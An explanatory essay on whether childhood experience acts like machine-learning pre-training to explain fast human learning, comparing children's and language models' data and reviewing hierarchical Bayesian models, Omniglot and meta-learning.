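# Early life experience as pre-training: does it explain how people learn new tasks from little data?

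## The claim, its premises and the rival explanations

People often pick up a new task from a handful of examples or a few hours of practice. One explanation is that they learned most of what the task requires while growing up, by looking, moving, talking and playing. Several researchers have compared this to pre-training, the stage of machine learning in which engineers train a neural network on a large and varied body of data before adapting it to a particular job. The comparison suggests the developmental pre-training hypothesis, that experience from birth to adulthood supplies the prior that makes later learning fast. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task that makes some solutions more likely than others before any data arrive. People can acquire a prior through experience or inherit one through their genes, and much of the argument over the hypothesis concerns how much comes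 from each.

### The teenager and the driving network

The usual illustration is learning to drive, which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used for years. In the version reported by Meta AI (2022), where he was then chief AI scientist, a teenager who has never driven learns in about 20 hours, while the best driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of practice runs in simulation. LeCun (2024) repeated the 20-hour figure in slides for a talk at Harvard.

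Learning to drive probably takes more than twenty hours. In several surveys cited in the British Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers* (2026), people who had passed the test reported practising for an average of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor, plus 13 to 20 hours with family or friends, or roughly 50 to 70 hours in all. In the United States, 47 states set a minimum of supervised practice for young learners as of November 2021, and about half of them set it at 50 hours, according to *GDL Supervised Hours* from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

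Newly licensed drivers also still lack mature skill. In 2024 Great Britain recorded about 127 drivers aged 17 to 24 killed or seriously injured for every billion miles that age group drove, against about 25 for drivers in their early fifties. Youth explains some of the difference, since the parts of the brain that weigh risks keep developing into the mid-twenties, but the Department for Transport also cites evidence that novices of every age crash more. So the "tens of hours" bring a teenager to the standard of a driving test, and a good deal of learning remains after that.

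Even so, that number is small compared with the machine's. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained one network design on sets of recorded driving ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the one before. The network received images from three cameras, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn", and learned to reproduce the path the car actually took over the next three seconds. Another group assembled about 30,000 hours of driving for *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024).

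Neural networks need such large amounts of data because their error usually falls slowly as the data grows. If *x* is the amount of training data, the error tends to shrink in proportion to *x* raised to a small negative power. With a power of −0.2, for example, each doubling of the data removes about 13% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

A network that starts from nothing has to learn from driving recordings that the grey strip is a surface, that things look larger as they come closer, and that a pedestrian is an object but a pedestrian's shadow is not. The teenager knew all this before the first lesson. Some real driving systems also have a head start, because developers can begin with a vision component already trained on ordinary photographs. Companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, so LeCun's complaint that machines cannot drive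 is out of date, though his complaint about how much data they need has held up better.

### How pre-training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers feed it examples, measure how wrong its output is, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights usually start out random, so the output is noise at first.

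Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, distinguish three sources for the error signal. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph labelled "dog". In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions and receives rewards. In self-supervised learning, the signal comes from the input. Engineers hide the next word of a sentence, or a patch of an image, and the network has to predict what is missing. Nobody needs to label the data, so the supply of training material is enormous. To predict missing words well, a network has to learn grammar, and then many facts about the world that the text describes.

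Pre-training is mostly learning of this self-supervised kind, on broad data, before anyone has chosen a specific task for the network. Researchers call a large network trained this way a foundation model. Cusack and colleagues propose that babies spend their helpless first months building one. Engineers can adapt a foundation model to a particular task in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of that task, which changes the weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. A user puts a few examples into the network's input, such as three sentences in an invented notation with their translations, and the network continues the pattern. Both allow few-shot learning, which means learning a new category, word or task from one or a few examples.

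*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, explains that a network pre-trained on a related task does not start from random weights, so its initial error is lower and it needs fewer samples to learn the new task.

*Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces* (2026) trained a network to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled recordings from electrodes inside people's skulls. It then fitted a simple output stage to labelled trials from people whose recordings the network had never received. With about 164 labelled trials, the pre-trained network matched the accuracy that a baseline without the pre-trained layers reached with 3,500, about 21 times as many.

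### Two kinds of data efficiency

The count of 164 trials excludes the unlabelled recordings that the network had processed beforehand. Whether they should be included depends on the question, and a lot of confusion about human learning comes from treating two different questions as one.

Within-task data efficiency is how few examples, trials or hours a learner needs to learn a new task, not counting its earlier experience. Lifetime data efficiency is how little total experience a learner needs to reach a given level of general ability, counting from birth for a person and from random weights for a machine. A learner can do very well on one measure and poorly on the other.

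The teenage driver shows how much the within-task and lifetime measures can differ. Suppose 60 hours of practice is typical. The within-task measure counts only those hours, which are less than a hundredth of the 8,192 hours in the largest set that Naumann and colleagues used. The lifetime measure also counts the preceding seventeen years, which at thirteen waking hours a day come to some 80,000 hours, so the driving lessons are less than a thousandth of the total. A network that started from random weights and trained on 8,192 hours of driving would have had about a tenth of the teenager's experience.

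Neither ratio shows who learns better. Nobody has given the teenager and that network the same driving test, so they may have reached different levels of skill. Most of the 80,000 hours had nothing to do with roads, and they taught the teenager to talk, cook, read faces and catch a ball, none of which the network can do. The arithmetic does show that "people need far less data than machines" can be true or false of the same person, depending on when we start counting their experience.

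Developmental pre-training is an answer to the within-task question of why people need so few examples to learn a new task. It does not answer the lifetime question of why a whole childhood needs so little data compared with training a large model, if it does. Cusack and colleagues estimate that infants use tens of thousands of times less data than machine foundation models, but this figure depends heavily on what counts as data. The hypothesis makes the lifetime question more pressing, because if childhood learning is what makes later learning efficient, we still need to explain how children learn so much in the first place.

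### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument for developmental pre-training runs as follows.

1. People learn many new tasks from few examples.
2. They come to those tasks with knowledge from related domains.
3. That knowledge is what cuts the number of examples they need.
4. They acquired the knowledge during their lives and did not inherit it.
5. Given such knowledge, an ordinary learning method is enough, and there is no need to suppose that people have a better one than machines.

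Hardly anyone disputes that people learn many things quickly or that they already know a lot when they start. *Learning to Play* points out that the subjects of human learning experiments do not start from zero, whereas most machine-learning runs have. But some things take people a long time to learn. Children need years to learn to read, and the violin takes longer. Adults who learn a language with unfamiliar sounds may never hear some of the distinctions properly. People learn quickly when a task resembles what they know, which is roughly what one would expect if prior knowledge explained their speed.

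Whether early experience explains how people learn new tasks from little data is a causal question, and an old experiment shows how to test it in machines. *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (Thrun, 1995) already used the example of a learner driver, who has picked up motor skills, traffic patterns, reasoning and language, among other things, before the first lesson. Thrun's programs had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses in photographs, with one training image of each. Some programs also received 100 images of each of five other objects: a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a drinks can and a book.

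Those extra pictures contained no shoes or sunglasses, so they could not serve as examples of the task. One of Thrun's methods used them to train a network to judge whether two images showed the same object. The network learned to ignore differences in rotation, distance and lighting. It could then compare any new photograph with its one picture of a shoe. This method got about 75% of the test images right, where guessing gives 50%. Three standard methods with no access to the other objects got about 60%.

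The advantage of prior knowledge was greatest when data were scarcest, which is also where human learning looks most impressive. After 20 training examples, the advantage had shrunk to 2.4 percentage points, with an ordinary network trained from scratch reaching 88.4% and the best method that used the other objects reaching 90.8%. The benefit also depended on how the program used the knowledge. One method trained a single network on all the objects at once, so that they would share an internal representation, and it reached only 62% from one image of each.

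Thrun measured transfer, which is the effect, helpful or harmful, of learning one thing on learning another. Transfer from hammers and hats to shoes is near transfer, because the tasks are similar. The driver example depends on transfer between less similar tasks, since walking through a crowd and riding a bicycle are only partly like steering a car. The less the earlier tasks resemble the new one, the less an experiment like Thrun's supports the inference that someone with related knowledge needs fewer examples because of it.

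The premise that the knowledge came from experience makes the hypothesis developmental. Without it, the first three premises would also fit an account in which evolution supplied everything. Recent machines make the last premise plausible. Cusack and colleagues point out that machines used to need thousands of labelled examples to learn a new task, while people needed only a few, and that foundation models have bridged this gap. Engineers achieved this largely by changing what the network had learned before it was given the task, rather than by finding a wholly new way to adjust its weights. An ordinary method may therefore be enough for people too, although these machines had far more text to learn from than any child hears.

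### Rival explanations

Four other explanations could account for the same facts. The first is an inherited prior, meaning structure, drives or biases that evolution shaped and the genome specifies, which are present without the relevant experience. The second is size, since the brain has vastly more connections than a network that fits in a car, and larger networks can often learn more from the same data. The third is that people may have a better learning method, one that changes those connections in a way that extracts more from each example than present algorithms do. The fourth is teaching by others, since a driving instructor picks the quiet road first, names the mistake as it happens and explains in a sentence what would take hours to learn by trial and error.

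Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, weighed two of these in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks the case for an inherited prior is strong in vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve. From memory, he believes that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. Since people learn those well too, he suspects that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

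That last inference counts against an inherited prior for programming but not against a learned one, because a student who takes up programming at eighteen already has language, arithmetic and years of following instructions. Sutskever would presumably reply that people learn from far less data than models do. When Patel suggested childhood as the human counterpart of pre-training, Sutskever granted some similarity but stressed that a fifteen-year-old, with a tiny fraction of a model's data, knows much less but knows it "much more deeply". That point concerns how efficiently people learn over a lifetime. A learned prior could still explain how the student learns programming, even if something else explains the depth of a fifteen-year-old's knowledge.

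These explanations can all be true at once. A person can inherit good eyes, have a large brain, gain seventeen years of visual experience and then learn from an instructor, so the question is how much each contributes. Sometimes the contributions are easy to separate. Suppose a learner with neither childhood experience nor a superior method needs 10,000 examples of some task, either advantage alone reduces that to 1,000, and both together reduce it to 100. Each advantage then reduces the number of examples by a factor of ten, so they contribute equally.

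But suppose the superior method does nothing for a learner without experience and improves learning tenfold only for a learner who has some. Then no single share describes the method's contribution, because it depends on the learner. Brain size and experience may well interact in this way. Cusack and colleagues note that larger networks gain more from self-supervised pre-training. A large network trained directly on a few examples tends to fit chance features of those examples, and broad experience beforehand reduces this risk. A large brain might therefore be little advantage without early experience.

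### What the claim predicts

If developmental pre-training is right, at least four things should follow.

People should learn more slowly when they can't use their prior knowledge. For example, an adult should need many more attempts than usual at a task in which familiar objects are disguised or gravity pulls in a different direction. A slowdown would show that people rely on prior knowledge, but not whether they learned or inherited it, because these changes can disrupt inherited expectations as easily as learned ones.

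Prior knowledge should speed up learning, both in people who first practise related tasks and in machines that first train on related data. Thrun's results with photographs and the brain recordings both fit this prediction. They show that experience can produce fast learning, but leave open whether it is the reason people learn fast.

The claim also predicts that very young children, and people who missed some kind of early experience, will learn new things more slowly. This prediction separates learned from inherited priors better than the first two, since an inherited prior should be there with or without the experience. The difficulty should also be specific to the missing experience, so someone who grew up without sight and later gained it should struggle more with new visual tasks than with new tunes. Both comparisons are complicated by other differences, since a baby differs from a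 ten-year-old in brain maturity as well as experience, and children who missed one kind of experience through neglect have usually missed several others, along with proper food.

Finally, a general learning system that received a child's experience should become as quick as a child at learning new things. This is the strongest test of the claim among the four predictions, because the system would have no human genome and engineers could give it an ordinary learning method. If it succeeded, we would know that experience plus an ordinary method is enough, though children might still learn differently. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might lack something inherited or might be too small. The recording of the child's experience might also have missed something important, since a head-mounted camera records what the child sees and hears but not the feel of a cup or the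 decision to reach for it.

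## How much experience a person has had by the age of twelve

If developmental pre-training is right, people must bring a lot of experience to a new task, but researchers disagree about how much they have. Sutskever told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of the data that goes into pre-training a model. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has already taken in fifty times as much data as the largest language models. The estimates differ mostly because of what they count. Children have had very little data if it is measured in words, but LeCun was counting the signals that travel from the eyes to the brain.

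Twelve is a useful age for the comparison because by then most children speak their language fluently and can learn a board game from its rules. They have been awake for about 200 million seconds, or 55,000 hours.

### Words

Researchers measure how many words children hear with small recorders and software that estimates how much nearby adults say. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports these estimates for 84 two-year-olds. The average child heard 17,267 adult words a day, and individual children heard between 4,228 and 34,418. If those rates held from birth to the age of twelve, the average child would hear about 76 million words, and the children at the two extremes would hear about 19 million and 151 million.

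Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, reached nearly the same range by a different method. He took a million words a month as a rough upper limit and 100,000 a month for children who hear little speech, which gives 144 million and 14 million words by twelve. Even someone who reads two or three books a week gains only about 10 million words a year from them. Recordings of children under four that Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017 imply a few million words a year, or tens of millions by twelve. The usual round figure of 100 million is therefore a little high for the average child.

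Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three-quarters of a word each. A 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, partly a reply to the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, lists the amount of training text for several open models: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. That is roughly 11 to 30 trillion words, or 110,000 to 300,000 times what a child hears by twelve. For a child in the quietest of the 84 homes, the ratio is 600,000 to 1.6 million.

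These ratios have grown quickly. In 2023 Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, using models trained on 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens. In 2025 the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics said in *Brains over Bots* that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At the average two-year-old's rate of 6.3 million words a year, 92,000 years comes to about 580 billion words, close to the size of the training corpus for GPT-3, a model from 2020. The same calculation for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens gives about 1.8 million years.

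Language models therefore get far more words than a child does. But the number of words a child hears may not matter much for learning new tasks. Frank points out that children who hear up to ten times less speech than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Children also hear words alongside everything else they are experiencing. When someone at the zoo points and says "zebra", the child can already pick out an animal, its legs and its stripes, and only has to attach a name. A language model that trains on text alone has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra".

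### What the eyes send to the brain

LeCun's argument starts from the optic nerves, which run from the eyes to the brain and contain about a million fibres each. He gave the calculation in the Harvard slides that mention the learner driver, and again in a 2024 interview that the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He measures data in bits and bytes. A bit can answer one yes-or-no question, and a byte is eight bits.

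LeCun assumed that each of the two million optic nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 million. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and so has received about 1,150 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Ten trillion tokens of text at two bytes each take up 20 terabytes. The child has received about 57 times as much data, which LeCun rounds to 50.

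The 10 bytes per fibre is the least certain number in this calculation. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate in guinea pigs. They laid the animals' retinas on a grid of electrodes and showed them short films of natural scenes, with motion like that an eye encounters when it jumps, drifts or watches something go past. They showed each film 60 to 100 times. If a cell fires at the same moments on every showing, its firing carries information about the film. Differences between showings are noise.

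After subtracting the noise, Koch and colleagues found average rates of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. The guinea pig's whole optic nerve, with about 100,000 fibres, carried about 875,000 bits a second. They estimated that a human retina, with ten times as many fibres, would send data at roughly the speed of an Ethernet connection, or about 10 million bits a second. That is about 10 bits a second per fibre. LeCun had assumed 10 bytes, so his rate was eight times too high.

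The LessWrong essay repeats LeCun's calculation with the lower rate, and counts the second eye as adding only 20% to the first because both eyes see much the same scene. A million fibres at 10 bits a second each, times 1.2, gives 12 million bits a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, that comes to 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 300 terabytes. LeCun's assumptions would give about 4 petabytes over the same twelve years.

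The essay also updates the amount of text to 40 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, they fill 80 terabytes, about a quarter of the child's total. But two bytes is the space a token takes up on a disk, and a token carries much less information than that because English is so predictable. For example, anyone who has read "the cat sat on the m" has a good idea of the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that a character of English carries only about one bit once the reader knows what came before. A token of about four characters then carries 4 bits instead of 16, and the whole corpus holds about 20 terabytes of information. By this measure, a twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered 15 times as much as the text.

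Two years later, LeCun lowered his ratio of visual data to text for a four-year-old from 50 to about 1. In a 2026 talk in Paris, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimated that all the text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount by eye. The visual estimate fits the guinea pig measurements well, since 12 million bits a second over 16,000 hours is 86 terabytes.

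The 15-fold figure for a twelve-year-old is also a rough estimate. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites rates of 13 to 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells, but only 2 to 3 bits a second for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. The ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 30, depending on which rate is closest to that of a human fibre.

### Ten bits per second

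Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people typically use information at a rate on the order of 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit per character. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits in that time, or about 12 a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at 18 bits a second, and the record for memorising strings of ones and zeros at 5. A few activities have higher rates, such as reading, at 28 to 45 bits a second.

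The rate covers only choices that affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

At 10 bits a second, a twelve-year-old has used about 250 megabytes, or 1/80,000 of the information in the text corpus. This reverses the earlier conclusion about the same child and corpus.

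Other estimates fall between these two. *The restless brain* reports that about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, a million leave it, and 10,000 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) adds up all the senses, gets 474,000 bits a second, and concludes that a three-year-old has probably had as much data as Llama 65B, a language model of that year. The table below applies each rate to the same 200 million seconds and compares the total with the 20 terabytes of information in 40 trillion tokens.

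| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age twelve | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-detecting cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 40 petabytes | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at LeCun's 2024 rate | 160 million | 4 petabytes | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at the corrected rate (LessWrong essay) | 12 million | 300 terabytes | 15 times as much |
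| Signal leaving the eyes (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 25 terabytes | about the same |
| All senses (*On the efficiency of human intelligence*) | 474,000 | 12 terabytes | about half |
| Signal reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 250 gigabytes | 80 times less |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 250 megabytes | 80,000 times less |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 160 million, but neither is a fair comparison. The top row counts light that the retina discards before anything reaches the brain. The bottom row counts only what the child used but all of the text, most of which a model does not keep. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 15 trillion training tokens hold about 7.5 terabytes of information, so the model cannot have stored more than about a tenth of it.

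Ten bits a second may understate experience, because people might also learn from things they never consciously notice. Zheng and Meister think this effect is tiny. Their example is an experiment that raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, so the kittens saw lines within about 20 degrees of upright rather than at every angle. Even if their brains adjusted perfectly, the kittens learned only that angles fall in a range of 40 degrees out of 180, which is log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same range applies across the whole visual field, so the brain does not have to learn it again for each spot.

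This works for simple statistics such as the angles of lines, but a child also learns by sight what a dog looks like from behind and how spilled milk spreads, which would take more than two bits. The argument is also about how much the kitten learned, not how much it had to see to learn it. A network may process terabytes of pictures to extract a small amount of useful structure, and we would still say it trained on terabytes.

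### Why raw bits mislead

Measuring experience by behaviour gives too low a count, but counting the bits that the optic nerve carries gives one that is too high. At 12 million bits a second, a child's eyes send the brain 14 billion bits during twenty minutes over a bowl of cereal. That is as much information as about 2.7 billion words of English text, 27 times as many as the child will hear by the age of twelve, and the child does not learn that much from the meal.

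Most of the bits that the optic nerves deliver are redundant. The bowl looks almost the same from one second to the next, and neighbouring fibres report on overlapping patches of the scene. Koch and colleagues treated each fibre as independent, and they say that a proper total would have to allow for the overlap. Their method removed the noise and some of the repetition within each fibre's signal, but not the repetition between fibres or between one breakfast and the next. The estimate for text already excludes most of its predictability, because it counts 4 bits per token instead of 16. The 15 to 1 ratio therefore overstates the child's advantage. If 93% of what the optic nerves deliver is redundant, the child has no advantage.

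Video is more redundant than text, but LeCun argues that self-supervised learning depends on redundancy, as Le (2025) summarises in *Model Distillation*. This is true, since a network could learn nothing by predicting the hidden parts of an input if they were unrelated to the visible parts. But it shows only that a network can learn from repetitive data, not that the thousandth view of the same kitchen teaches it as much as the first. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* gives a better reply by pointing out that text corpora are repetitive too. The web contains many explanations of how to boil an egg, and an estimate of one bit per character accounts for how predictable each sentence is but not for repetition across pages.

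A home also has less variety than the web. Sutskever's five-year-old saw mostly the inside of one house. Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten waking hours a day. That is 3,600 objects a day and 1.3 million in the first year, about as many as there are photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training vision systems. Continuing at that rate until twelve would give about 16 million, whereas collections of captioned pictures for training image models now contain billions. Many of the baby's "new" objects must also be repeats, such as the same cup or face seen the day before, since few homes contain a million different things.

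Zheng and Meister explain that visual resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and that people often miss even conspicuous things when they are attending to something else. They suggest testing the impression of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail by asking dinner guests to shut their eyes and describe the table. Most of what enters the eye leaves no memory that a person could report.

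Discarding input is not always a loss, though, because the child chooses what to look at next. A baby who turns a cup over to see the bottom has chosen an informative view, which a network training on a fixed set of pictures cannot do. A thousand views that the child selected may teach more than a thousand that a camera recorded in arbitrary order, and none of the bit counts measures this difference.

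### Which claims about human data survive

By the age of twelve, children have encountered around a hundred thousand times less language than the models, and no reasonable adjustment for reading or talkative parents comes close to closing the gap.

By age twelve, a child's eyes have probably sent the brain more bits than a large text corpus contains. The best estimate is 4 to 15 times as many, depending on how one measures the text, and at age four the two totals are about equal. But this holds only if we don't discount repetition over minutes and days, and only when the comparison is with text. Byrnes objects that leading models also train on images, which should count toward the models' total, and that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't need sight. If the point about blind people is right, most of the child's bits have little to do with general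 ability.

Children have probably not had more varied data or used more data. The count of objects and the estimates for behaviour both suggest the opposite.

The developmental pre-training account of fast learning requires only that people have had a great deal of experience compared with what a new task supplies, as the learner driver has. It does not depend on any comparison with machines. The premise holds whether experience is counted in hours or in bits, because any rate for converting hours to bits applies equally to the driving lessons and to the years before them, and so cancels out.

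Children learn to talk, and to reason about what they hear, from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. The 300 terabytes of visual data they take in could make up the difference only if seeing the world teaches them much of what a language model has to learn from text.

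## How learning earlier tasks can make a later one cheaper

A twelve-year-old has far more experience than any new task provides, but that experience helps only if some of it carries over. The answers to old tasks rarely do, because a new task has different answers. Knowledge of what similar tasks are usually like can carry over, though, and it rules out most of the possible answers before the child sees any examples. The child then needs fewer examples to learn the new task.

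### One marble instead of ten

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated in 1955 how earlier learning can help with a later task, using bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. They then draw a single black marble from a new bag. One marble is weak evidence by itself, but most people would bet that the rest of the bag is black, because each earlier bag held a single colour. Goodman called this sort of general knowledge about what the bags have in common an overhypothesis.

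Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) turned the example into mathematics in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. A simplified version needs only one formula. The learner's prior covers the possible proportions of black marbles in the new bag, and a convenient way to write it is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. They work like imaginary marbles that the learner has already drawn, *a* black and *b* white. After *n* real draws, *k* of them black, the probability that the next marble is black is

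(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

A learner who knows nothing about the bags might start with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every proportion of black marbles as equally likely. After one black marble, this learner predicts black with probability 2/3, and it takes ten black marbles in a row to reach 11/12. A learner who has found that every earlier bag held one colour might start with Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of the probability on bags that are nearly all black or nearly all white. After one black marble, that learner predicts black with probability 1.1/1.2, which is also 11/12.

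The learner with a prior from earlier tasks therefore learns as much from one marble as the other would from ten. Both used the same formula on the same marble, and only their priors differed. The developmental pre-training hypothesis needs this effect to explain quick learning without a better learning method.

### Where the prior comes from

Kemp and colleagues' model learns the prior as well as using it. Its bottom level is the colour mix of each bag, θ. The next level describes the whole stack with α, which measures how mixed the bags tend to be, and β, the average share of each colour across all the bags. A small α means that each bag is close to a single colour. Multiplying α by the shares in β gives the parameters of the Beta distribution, so Beta(0.1, 0.1) corresponds to an α of 0.2 and equal shares of black and white.

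Learning one bag's θ doesn't help the learner with the next bag, but α and β apply to every bag in the stack, including unopened ones.

A learner gets evidence about α by comparing marbles from the same bag. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *a*), the chance that a second marble matches the first is (1 + *a*) / (1 + 2*a*). That is 0.917 when *a* is 0.1 and 0.667 when *a* is 1, so each matching pair favours the first prior over the second by a factor of 1.375. If a learner draws two marbles from each of 20 bags and every pair matches, together they favour the first prior by a factor of 1.375<sup>20</sup>, or about 580. Drawing only one marble from each bag would provide no evidence for either prior over the other, because both give the first marble an even chance of being black.

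The same arithmetic explains one of the model's more surprising predictions, that seeing a few examples from each of many groups teaches more about groups in general than seeing many examples from a few. Kemp and colleagues gave the model 64 marbles from single-colour bags, divided up in different ways, and it became most confident that bags in general are uniform when it received two marbles from each of 32 bags. In the comparison of the two priors, those 32 pairs give odds of about 27,000 to 1, whereas 32 marbles from each of two bags give only about 130 to 1.

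After receiving 20 marbles from each of ten bags of white marbles and ten bags of black ones, the model received one black marble from a new bag and estimated that 99% of that bag was black. A second version, which could learn about individual bags but not about bags in general, estimated 75%, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags had contained.

Learning across bags can also show that a single example is weak evidence. In a 1983 experiment, psychologists asked people to imagine meeting one member of an island tribe called the Barratos, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that nearly all Barratos were brown but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Kemp and colleagues' model did the same when given data on 20 tribes in which skin colour was uniform within each tribe and obesity ranged from 10% to 40%. People had learned when to generalise from one case, which is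 more useful than a general readiness to do so.

The model can also learn a general rule while it is still uncertain about individual cases. In one simulation, it received one pair of marbles from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two pairs were mixed, five were all white and five were all black. The model remained unsure about the contents of any one bag but became fairly certain that bags in this stack were mixed. This bears on how much of the prior people inherit. Psychologists often take the very early appearance of abstract knowledge, such as an infant's expectation that objects hold together as they move, as a sign that it is innate. Kemp and colleagues suggest that children may have learned some of this knowledge quickly, from many observations that each weakly support it.

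The model still needs some prior knowledge that it doesn't learn. The researchers set its initial expectations about α by hand and built in the ideas that marbles come in bags and that colour is worth tracking. Kemp and colleagues agree that every learner needs some initial knowledge, but they hope to show that it can be simple enough for anyone to accept as innate.

### Learning a letter from one example

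Handwritten characters are much closer than marbles to the things people learn in life. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 hand-drawn copies of each. The main test is to see one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and pick out another copy of it from 20 characters in that alphabet. Forty people were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing. They could probably have done better, since they answered quickly and weren't rewarded for accuracy.

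The researchers also wrote a program called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a character as instructions for drawing it. The instructions specify pen strokes, the smaller movements that make up each stroke, and where one stroke begins relative to another. Given a picture, BPL searches for instructions that could have produced it, then calculates how likely the same instructions are to have produced each of the 20 candidates.

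Before the test, BPL trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, with recordings of the pen's movements. It learned which strokes are common, how many a character usually has and how much two copies of the same character differ. These facts play the same role as α and β because they apply to characters in general, including ones that were not in the training data.

BPL's error rate on the test was 3.3%. It rose to 11.0% when the researchers disrupted what BPL had learned about how copies of the same character vary, and to 14.0% when they instead prevented it from building characters out of several strokes. BPL could also draw new copies of a character after one example, and human judges picked out the machine's drawings 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

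Thirty alphabets is far more than most people know, so the researchers tried training on five. The table gives each learner's error rate, as a percentage. The two figures in the last column are for different sets of five alphabets.

| Learner | After 30 alphabets | After 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| BPL, with knowledge of variation disrupted | 11.0 | not reported |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5 | 24.0 and 22.3 |
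| Network that practised on one-example tests | 13.7 | 30.8 and 29.3 |

The last row comes from *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a follow-up by the same three researchers in which they retrained one of the best later networks on the original test. With less background training, the networks made roughly twice as many errors, while BPL's error rate hardly changed.

BPL needed so little experience because its makers had, in effect, built in the knowledge that people produce characters by moving a pen. They note that a deeper version could perhaps learn this. For now, the Omniglot results support two of the rival explanations, learned priors and inherited ones. BPL's background training cut its errors by about 70%, which shows how much a learned prior can help. But its built-in knowledge of pens determined how much training it needed, as an inherited prior might in a child. The human results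 can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the participants were adults who had been writing for years.

Some later networks made fewer errors than people. One reached an error rate of 1.5%, but its training set had four times as many characters, created by rotating the originals in steps of 90 degrees, plus stretched and distorted copies. Others reached low error rates on an easier test, in which the candidates come from different alphabets and so look less alike. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) noted that most published work on Omniglot used that easier version.

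How much earlier learning helps also depends on which parts of it a network reuses. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples in Computational Models* describes a vision network that learned new categories from as few as two positive examples when it could use concepts it already had, much as a person might describe a platypus as a bit like a duck, a beaver and a sea otter. The network needed significantly more examples when it reused simpler visual features from an earlier stage of its processing. This may be why broad knowledge helps people learn new things more than good eyesight alone does.

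### Networks that practise learning

The designers of BPL and the marble model chose in advance what kind of general knowledge their programs would learn. An ordinary neural network can learn something similar through meta-learning, which Irie and Lake (2024) describe in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice* as practising the right skill.

In ordinary training, a network learns one task from one set of data. In meta-learning, it trains on a long series of small tasks, called episodes. The input in each episode is a few solved examples followed by a question, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more probable given this input. The rules change from one episode to the next, so memorising earlier answers doesn't help. Over many episodes, the weights come to carry out a general procedure for working out the rules from the examples.

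After training, the network can learn a new task in context, which means that the examples change its activity but not its weights. The weights play the role of α and β, and the activity plays the role of θ. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link between this kind of training and Bayesian inference.

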